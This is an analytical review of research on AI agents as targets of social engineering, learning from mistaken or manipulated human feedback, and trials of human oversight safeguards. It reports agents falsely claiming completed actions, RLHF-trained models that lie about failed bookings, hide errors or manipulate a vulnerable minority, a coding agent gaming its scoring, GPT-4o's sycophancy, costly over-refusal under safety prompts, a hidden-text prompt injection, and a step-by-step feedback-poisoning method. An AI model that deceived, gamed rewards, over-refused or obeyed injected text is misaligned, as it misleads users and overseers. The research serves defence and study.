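No model did best in every condition. GPT-5.4 resisted attacks in Chinese conversation well but did much worse in English and when the messages contained injected instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the injected instructions than without, perhaps because they made the attack easier to recognize. The Chinese and English tasks were written for different customs and services, so the gaps between them may have little to do with language itself.

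The agents rarely checked what they were told. In the Chinese tasks, the 11 models used their tools to verify, on average, about 14 per cent of the points they could have verified, and none reached 32 per cent. They also falsely claimed to have done things such as calling the police. A user who read such a claim would believe that the agent had dealt with the threat.

### What the defences cost

The safety prompt, a set of added instructions, cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese almost to zero. But when He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 genuine requests from the user's contacts, it refused 45 per cent of them without the safety prompt and 55 per cent with it. If Ruth's payment agent refused half of her suppliers' genuine requests, she would soon replace it or switch the protection off. The safety prompt also increased GLM-5's false claims about completed actions from 187 to 221.

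Training gave a better balance between resisting attacks and accepting genuine requests. He and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small model, for verifying stories and resisting pressure, and penalised it for dangerous actions. The success rate of the Chinese attacks fell from 84.3 to 38.8 per cent, and the model refused only 5 per cent of genuine requests. However, GPT-5.4 played the attacker in both training and testing, so the small model may have learned to resist GPT-5.4's style more than social engineering in general.

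Attacks became much more successful at the third level, where the agent can't reach anyone. He et al. conclude that the availability of verification is the main defence. But the third level also gives the attacker more personal information and a longer script, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of verification. It would also be odd if verification explained most of the agents' resistance, since they used it so rarely.

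### Checking more and still being fooled

*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion benchmark that lets the attacker send forged images, documents, websites and videos. It tested seven newer models on 608 tasks, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the attacker. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 5 (7.1 per cent) and most often against GPT-5.6 Sol (34.5 per cent).

To find out what the forgeries contributed, the researchers ran 86 of the third-level scenarios with and without them. With the forgeries, the agents verified 65.1 per cent of the points they could have checked, compared with 54.7 per cent without them. Attacks still succeeded more often with the forgeries, in 29.2 per cent of cases compared with 19.9 per cent. Six of the seven models did worse, and MiniMax-M3 did very slightly better. The effect over the whole benchmark may be smaller, because attacks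 with forgeries succeeded in only 19.9 per cent of all the third-level tasks.

In one task, for example, an attacker posing as the user's wife proposed a family holiday. GPT-5.6 Sol compared a screenshot, a brochure, an application and a website, found that they agreed, and paid. The attacker controlled all four, just as one agent had run both accounts that argued with Demir over myNetwork.

A check helps only if the answer comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The same forger could have produced the website and letterhead of Tom's firm and the telephone number on its invoice. Ruth's agent should instead use the number the firm recorded years ago. Even that could fail if accomplices had taken over the line. At the benchmark's fourth level, where they had, the overall success rate was 27.4 per cent, up from 19.9 per cent at the third level, although the tasks at the two levels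 could differ in other ways too.

A safety prompt again reduced the harm without making the agent better at recognising forgeries. In the Chinese tasks, it cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 34.8 to 10.8 per cent, while the share of forgeries the model failed to recognise rose from 50.4 to 63.5 per cent. That may be acceptable for security, since a bank that refuses all unusual transfers doesn't need to know which letters are fake. But the agent's user will still have trouble telling whether a refusal was well judged or automatic.

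### Comparing people and agents as targets

In the phishing experiment, 54 per cent of the people who received an AI-written email clicked the link. In the Chinese tasks of the first SEA benchmark, attacks on the 11 models succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time on average. These figures are not comparable, because a click is a small act that may lead nowhere, while a success in SEA means that the agent made a payment or gave away a secret, usually after a long conversation. HAT-Lab's 8.6 per cent is not comparable with either figure, because it measures noticing.

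The rates also depend heavily on who designs the attack. He and colleagues found that attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time when people working with fraud specialists wrote the tasks, but at most 31.3 per cent of the time when language models wrote them. None of these experiments compared people and agents fairly, which would require giving both the same messages, means of checking and time to decide.

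The experiments point to some differences in how people and agents fail. A few added sentences changed GPT-5.4's behaviour drastically, whereas people in HAT-Lab mostly did not read a disclaimer. An attacker who can obtain a copy of a model can also practise on it in private, which is impossible with a person like Ruth. The attacker can then use the best script against everyone whose agent runs on that model. Replacing people with agents could therefore reduce the number of successful frauds but make each success easier to repeat.

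HAT-Lab and SEA each cover half of what might happen at the importing firm. HAT-Lab started with a compromised agent and tested whether the user noticed. In SEA, the agent could pay without asking anybody. Multiplying a success rate from one by a failure rate from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the combined risk, because the lies that fool an agent may also be the ones a person finds hardest to spot.

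### Demand effects, stakes and the number of attacks

People in an experiment may behave as they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain their results, because people who were just being agreeable would not still hold the new opinion months later. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could have been politeness. Demand effects are less of a concern for the comparison between AI and human persuaders, since people had similar reasons to be agreeable to both.

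In HAT-Lab, a demand effect could work in either direction. The tutorial encouraged people to concentrate on the task, and paid participants have good reason to finish it. But a question about anything "unusual or questionable" might lead people to remember doubts they had not had at the time.

Participants also had little to lose. The job applicants and patients in HAT-Lab were invented, and the donors in the charity experiment were giving away a bonus they had just received. People would probably take more care with their own money, but higher stakes don't always make people careful. Heiding and colleagues emailed people at their own inboxes, where a careless click could have had real consequences, and more than half of those who received a personalised email clicked.

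Agents have no money of their own to lose, but they may behave differently if they treat a situation as artificial, as Mythos 5 did even with real systems. An agent that suspects a test might act more carefully, or might send money because it believes the money isn't real.

These experiments differ most from ordinary life in how often attacks occur. Every conversation in the main SEA tests was an attack, and so was nearly every task in HAT-Lab, whereas most of Ruth's messages come from her real suppliers. When most requests are genuine, the harm from refusing them can outweigh the benefit of stopping fraud. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate in He and colleagues' multimodal benchmark, but it also refused 32.1 per cent of legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 were fraudulent and both rates carried over, the agent would probably stop the one fraud but refuse about 320 legitimate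 requests.

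## What agents learn from mistaken or manipulated people

A wrong judgement can have lasting effects because learning agents store people's judgements or train on them. Suppose Ruth gives a good rating to a summary she has not read. Her agents may note in their memory file that she likes such summaries. That changes their behaviour at once, but only in her firm, and she can open the file and delete the note. The company that makes the underlying model may also collect the rating and train on it. That effect comes later but reaches every customer, and nobody can find Ruth's rating in the trained model and remove it.

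Some ratings are misleading even when they are sincere. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user tricked a model into breaking its rules and then praised its answers. A developer who trained the model on that praise would reward it for breaking its rules.

### From a comparison to a changed model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

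P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is one half. A lead of 2.2 points raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 0.9. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match how often people chose each answer. The language model then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes how an algorithm gradually changes the language model's internal weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process measures how often people preferred similar answers, not whether an answer was good.

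Two newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on single answers marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both treat the labels as correct, so the model learns the same errors.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose people who judge carefully prefer the better of two answers with probability 0.9, and that 10 per cent of labels then flip at random because someone clicked the wrong button. The better answer then wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the comparisons, and the score gap fitted to these choices falls from 2.2 to about 1.5. The better answer still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below one half.

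Suppose no rater misclicks, but only some can check the facts. Raters who can check prefer the true answer with probability 0.9, while the rest prefer it with probability 0.3 because the false answer sounds more confident. If a share q of raters can check, the true answer wins with probability 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q, which exceeds one half only if q is more than one third. If a quarter can check, the true answer wins 45 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns to score the false one higher. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters would make the scores more precise but would not correct this error.

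Training can also turn a small majority among raters into a strong habit in the model. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the standard method, training that fully meets its objective multiplies the model's starting odds between two answers by e^(lead/λ), where the lead is the natural log of the odds that raters prefer the first answer to the second, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time, raters prefer the false one 55 to 45, and λ is 0.1, the trained model gives the false answer about 88 per cent of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses one error that raters can share, which is to favour answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of accuracy.

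Random errors are less harmful but can be hard to notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped a growing share of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. The preferred answer's average lead in score halved with 16 per cent of the labels swapped for one model and 33 per cent for a larger one. The usual accuracy measure missed much of this decline because it counts only which answer scored higher, not by how much. Swapping half the labels leaves nothing to learn, but the scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer.

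### Raters who see only part of the work

Some raters can't check an agent's work because it was done out of their sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches the agent in this case. In its model, a rater sees only certain signs of what the agent did and forms a belief about the rest. The rater then chooses between behaviors by a formula like Bradley-Terry's, but one that uses the value the rater expects instead of the true value. Standard training therefore rewards the agent for how good its work looks to the rater.

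Lang and colleagues define two ways that learning from mistaken raters goes wrong. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the agent's work more than they would overestimate the best possible work, and they give it a higher score. In overjustification, the agent gets raters to underestimate its work less, but the work itself gets worse. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to plan the next step.

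They prove that deceptive inflation, overjustification or both must occur whenever training settles on behaviour that looks best to the raters but is not, provided that the truly best behaviour does not also look best. Let J be the average true value of the agent's work and J_obs the average value that raters see in it. The difference J_obs − J equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The behaviour that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best behaviour, so the difference is larger. This requires either more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification.

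Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. In one example, an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log, and it can keep error messages out of the log. If the user isn't suspicious enough of a missing message, the agent learns in training to hide its errors. In another, a missing message is normal after a successful installation, and an agent trained by an overly suspicious user learns to fill the log with details the user doesn't want. In small simulations, agents switched between behaviours almost exactly where the mathematics predicted.

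The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, perfect optimisation, and a rater whose errors follow a simple formula. It does not show how large the overestimation will be in a real product. Lang and colleagues regard their model of the rater as optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They also tried telling the learning program what the rater could see and believed. This led to the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though by their own analysis one of the three was luck. When two outcomes look identical to the rater, no number of comparisons can show which one the rater would have preferred.

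### Learning to manipulate the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

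In another task, simulated users described a temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the rest rewarded sound advice. When only 2 per cent were of the first kind, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still advising the others properly. It learned to treat the two groups differently because this earned the most approval, although nobody had attacked it or asked it to discriminate.

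The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference to the chatbot's advice, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the first model learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training.

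These models are now old, and language models played all the users. The experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that 2 per cent of real people would reward it. Williams and colleagues point to a milder effect in a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year. That study used human raters and found that RLHF made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

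Cursor, a code editor, retrains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores. The company had been discarding training examples with invalid commands, so Composer issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose no points for code it had not written. Engineers noticed both behaviours and changed the scoring. Composer was exploiting gaps in the scoring rather than users' weaknesses, but it did so while deployed to real users.

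### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known deployed case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. It involved no attacker and no agent with tools. The updated model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this reward, together with changes to memory and other features, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the account doesn't establish how much of the effect came from the ratings.

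OpenAI explained why its checks had failed. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the model did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users. It judged that trial partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval it had used in training, so users who enjoy flattery would have favored the model both times.

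According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues had already found in existing comparisons that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. The problem also continued after the update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did.

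### Poisoning a model with votes

Dishonest ratings, like honest ones, can change a model for everyone. Feedback poisoning means giving false ratings to change what a model learns. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who can only write requests and vote on the answers.

The attacker could vote on the model's answers but couldn't write them, so the researchers used a request that told the model to toss a coin and reply with one sentence on heads and another on tails. One sentence stated that a "wag" is an African animal, and the other that no such species exists. The attacker voted for the first whenever it appeared. The researchers then used KTO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker.

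Afterwards, when asked to choose between two statements about wags without any coin toss, the model picked the false one 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In a similar experiment with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate of false choices from 34 to 73 per cent. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, so a large company can't rely on its honest users to outvote the attackers.

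The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the model kept to its old answers about wags and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 out of 10,000, it gave the attacker's answer 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was an exception, as the model wrote programs that skipped a security check in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it already knew both ways of writing them. With DPO instead of KTO, the model chose the false answer in only 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, which overstates how well the attack worked with DPO.

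The experiment did not test the attack on a commercial service, which might limit votes per account or discard requests that dictate the answer. The results support the claim that votes can plant a preference, particularly between things a model already knows how to do, but they give little reason to think that one person could easily teach ChatGPT a new fact.

Later results with DPO are also mixed. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10 per cent of the training pairs rewarded a negative stance towards AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of those pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to new requests. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports an attack on a small model that answers questions about images. The attack succeeded about 80 per cent of the time on one task, while the model stayed accurate on ordinary questions. However, the attacker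 designs the training pairs, which a user who can only vote cannot do.

### Do careless approvals become training data?

Mitchell and colleagues suggest something similar could happen without any attacker. If developers treat careless approvals as signs of success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make people even more careless.

Companies train models on whether users accept their suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor does this with the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion gets 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion's average score is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 25 per cent.

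Here p is the chance that a user accepts the suggestion, not the chance that it is correct. For example, alert users might accept a poor suggestion 15 per cent of the time and tired users 45 per cent. The model would learn to withhold it if all users were alert, but if half were tired, p would be 30 per cent and the model would learn to show it.

GitHub announced that, like Cursor, it would train on user data. From 24 April 2026, it would use data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. According to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*, that data includes the outputs that users accept or modify. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees had raised acceptance rates. A higher acceptance rate could mean that the code is better,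 or that people are more willing to accept it without careful review.

The rest of the argument is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". It assumes that companies train on people's permission for commands to run, which is different from their acceptance of a line of code. Composer's tricks show that an agent can learn to exploit the way a company scores it, but they did not work by making reviewers less attentive. To show that an agent can learn to do this, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then test whether people miss more faults in the second copy's work.

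Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that people with real work to do are hard to fool for long. They also measure whether an agent's edit stays in the code, which is better evidence than a click. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and an unnoticed security flaw will also stay in the code.

### Defences when the errors are shared

Developers can have several people rate each answer and take the majority. This works well when errors are random and independent. In the first worked example, a single label favours the better answer 82 per cent of the time, and a majority of three does so about 91 per cent of the time. Taking the majority makes the result less accurate when most people make the same error. If only a quarter of raters can check the answers, a single label favours the false answer 55 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 raters does so about 84 per cent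 of the time. Checking that raters agree has the same weakness, because people fooled by the same confident tone will agree.

Planted questions with known answers work better if they include faults that raters tend to miss. A developer could then give more weight to the raters who catch them. If the developer could identify the quarter of raters who can check and used only their labels, the true answer would again win 90 per cent of the time.

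Other methods correct the labels mathematically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one, Robust DPO, which reverses the effect of random flips. Flips at a rate ε bring the observed preference closer to one half, multiplying its distance by 1 − 2ε. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, Robust DPO corrects an observed 0.82 to (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9, the true value. In the group where only a quarter of raters can check, the same correction changes 0.45 to about 0.44, slightly further from the truth.

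Real labelling errors often follow patterns. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, while many correction methods assume a uniform error rate. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the researchers flipped labels to favour shorter answers. When they flipped 20 per cent or more, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than plain DPO, while their own method held up better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also proposes a new method, but acknowledges that no method can undo flips between answers of nearly equal quality.

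Capping the number of votes each account contributes to training makes more sense as a defence against poisoning than limiting the share of suspicious votes, because the absolute number of poisoned votes matters. An attacker with many accounts could evade the cap.

A held-out audit tests the trained model on cases that were not used in training and for which someone has independently established the truth. Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvals are usable for training only with independent checks of this kind. The GPT-4o trial used users' approval as its standard, so it was not such a check. For Ruth's payment agent, an auditor could compare approved transfers with suppliers' own records of payments received.

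An audit can still miss harm to a small group. If a model misleads only 2 per cent of users, a random sample of 200 conversations would include about four with those users, and a general benchmark might include none. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those the model was trained on, which usually only the developer can do. But the model they used as a judge sometimes failed to recognise subtle manipulation, so the auditor may also need to check what happened to the user afterwards, such as whether a ticket was actually booked.

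## Trials of permission designs, warnings and training

Researchers and companies recommend many more safeguards against harmful human decisions than they have tested. Mitchell and colleagues, for instance, did not test their remedies for lost skill on people who supervise agents. A good trial compares people who have a safeguard with similar people who don't. It also counts the legitimate actions people refuse, because people could avoid approving anything harmful by refusing everything, but then they would get no work done.

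### Permission rules written in advance

People who approve too much when an agent keeps interrupting them might do better if they set rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. Participants received 10 dollars for a session of about 11 minutes.

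The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven went beyond those goals, which Yan calls overreach. The assistant tried to phone the airport to confirm the flight, buy travel insurance for 12 dollars and a lounge pass for 25, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

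One group approved or refused every action as it came up. In another, an AI model had already allowed eight necessary actions and left ten for the participant to decide, including all the overreaching ones. Before the day began, the policy group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five necessary actions fitted none of these kinds and ran automatically.

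| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked (per cent) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted (per cent) | 40.3 | 46.1 | 66.8 |
| Total time, including writing rules (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who reviewed each action themselves (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with a model reviewer (3.2 to 25.8). After Yan corrected for six comparisons, only the difference from those who reviewed each action remained statistically reliable. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time,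 and the outcomes matched people's earlier preferences no better than those with the model reviewer did.

Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four kinds of action. The assistant attempted overreach 245 times. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these attempts, "allow" rules let 15 run automatically, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, so 148 overreach actions went ahead in total.

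The reason this group approved so much of what it saw is less clear. People who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so the approval rate excluded those most opposed to an action. This can't fully explain the high rate, because 60 per cent of all 245 attempts went ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who had written rules took a prompt as a sign that the system had already screened the action. Yan's experiment can't confirm this because the designs differed in several ways.

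When prompted, some participants also changed their minds and approved 24 of the 56 proposed actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Yet the policy group felt as much in control as the others.

An action can overreach without doing harm. Between 84 and 100 per cent of each group approved the call to the airport, which many real users would welcome. A public post about being away from home is more worrying, and people with rules approved it in 48 per cent of prompts, compared with 21 per cent for those asked to approve every action. Participants did not risk their own money or data. Yan recruited extra people for the policy group alone to even up the numbers, which weakens the randomisation. The gap was slightly larger, though, among the 94 people from the original random assignment.

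### Clearer prompts

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that a permission prompt should show what an action would bring about, given what the agent has already done. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The prompt doesn't reveal the problem, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

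Eighty unpaid volunteers each saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved (per cent) | Legitimate requests approved (per cent) | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16 |
| The exact details as well, such as file and recipient | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23 |
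| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 39 |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the same facts around the consequence was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals after adjustment, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the arrangement may have made no difference. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either the log or the rearranged version. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

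Every other request the volunteers saw was harmful, which probably kept them alert. Even with the plainest prompt, they refused 45 per cent of the harmful requests. Anthropic's paid testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The tasks also differed, so alertness may not explain the whole gap.

The trade-off also looks different when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the volunteers' rates applied to 1,000 requests, one of them harmful. Replacing the plainest prompt with the one focused on consequences would raise the chance of stopping the harmful request from 45 to 76 per cent, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That might be worthwhile for Ruth's largest transfers, but probably not for every change to a file.

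The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequences. In a test without volunteers, the program that generates the statements recognised 107 of 120 violations. A person who has learned to rely on it might approve one of the other 13 with more confidence than before. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which a display that helped people find agents' errors faster also increased their false confidence, and think the next study should show people wrong or incomplete summaries and see who notices.

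### Friction and second reviewers

Designers can also slow people down on purpose with a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think before accepting a machine's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. In it, such steps changed participants' behaviour but made the system harder to use and did not affect everyone equally.

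*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that the advice introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the people designers most want to slow down.

How much a review exercise reduces overreliance on AI seems to depend on which question people are asked. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. An exercise about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to their mental effort. They thought a different exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose a safeguard by user preference would have chosen a less effective one.

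Five studies with 731 people, reviewed in *AI Watchdog*, help explain these mixed results. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. This fits the HAT-Lab experiment, where alerts helped most when the output was easy to check. People also need time to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reasonably warns, though not from experimental results, that adding a forcing step without relaxing an impossible deadline could leave people less time for the cases that matter most.

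All these experiments concern advice or text, so they don't show how many harmful commands or payments friction would stop.

A firm could also require another reviewer, who helps only by catching what the existing one misses. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands gives a rough idea of how much a person might add to a model's checks. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the 1,053 commands and let through about 116. The testers refused six of those, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the model's. The commands that got past the model were apparently harder for people to recognise as well, and human review would have added less than one percentage point to the share that auto mode blocked.

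Two people looking at the same screen may make even more of the same errors. If Ruth's manager has to countersign large payments, the manager should see something Ruth did not, such as the account number in the firm's own records. Calling the supplier on a number the firm already has would serve the same purpose.

### Phishing training at a hospital group

Researchers have tested security training in much larger trials. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied this method among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a medical centre in California. The employer sent ten different emails over eight monthly rounds in 2023.

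The employer randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Anyone in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got a page of general advice, a general question-and-answer exercise, a page about the email they had just fallen for, or an exercise about that email.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5 per cent lower, a statistically reliable difference but a small one compared with the differences between emails. A fake message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of its recipients, and one about holiday policy from 30.8 per cent. Training helped most with a fake login warning, which 3.4 per cent of the control group and a little over 1 per cent of the trained groups clicked. About 31 per cent clicked the holiday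 policy message whether or not they were in a trained group.

A small reduction per person helps an organisation even less, because an attacker may need only one click. If each of 20 untrained employees has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, independently of the others, at least one will click about 88 per cent of the time. Cutting each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that to about 82 per cent.

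The 1.7 points may understate how much a lesson helps someone who sees it. Only employees who clicked got a lesson, and a tenth of the staff clicked in a typical round, so the trained groups included many people who had not yet seen any training. But 56 per cent of all employees clicked at least once during the study, so not clicking in one round is weak evidence that someone doesn't need help.

People who got a lesson mostly ignored it. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people finished only 24 per cent.

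### Who finishes the training

Among employees who received an interactive exercise, the odds of later clicking were 19 per cent lower for those who had finished one than for those who had not. This is the trial's most encouraging result, but the employer randomly assigned only the exercises, not whether people completed them, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues offer a reason to think the exercise itself helped. If careful people were more likely to finish any training, those who finished the static pages should also have clicked less, and they did not. This argument is only partly convincing because finishing a static page takes one click at the bottom, while finishing an exercise means answering all its questions, so different kinds of people could finish each format.

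Selection also complicates the opposite result, that each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking again. Only people who keep clicking can complete several lessons, so those who did were probably the more vulnerable employees. The researchers adjusted for the number of earlier clicks, which reduces this problem but can't remove every difference between people.

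Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, tried to separate the effect of clicking and being taught from lasting differences between people. They used records of 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Someone who had clicked in one campaign had a 20 per cent chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9 per cent for someone who had not. Most of that gap came from the lasting differences. After adjusting for these, they estimate that a click followed by a teaching page still raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

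Every employee who clicked saw a teaching page, so these records can't show how people would have behaved without one. They suggest that the page's content matters. Pages that discussed emotions or mental shortcuts and urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the increase, while pages that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. However, each campaign paired one email with one page, and 17 pairs are too few to separate the effects of the page and the email with much confidence.

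### Should operators be trained?

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend structured training for operators of multi-agent systems. Such training is a sensible precaution, but the hospital results are a reason not to rely on it.

The best case for training comes from the employees who finished an interactive exercise and from earlier studies with better results. Laboratory volunteers often got better at recognising phishing after a lesson of several minutes. Ho and colleagues also cite Siadati and colleagues' analysis of a company with 19,000 employees. The analysis found that training helped people identify persuasive attacks, but it had no randomised control group. An employer could give operators paid time to practise, so that their training is closer to the laboratory lessons than to a page that someone closes after ten seconds.

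Requiring people to take training may not be enough. The hospital group also required an annual security course, and people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before. This comparison was not randomised and could not detect a benefit that lasted the whole year. In earlier studies, security quiz scores fell back to their pre-training level within months.

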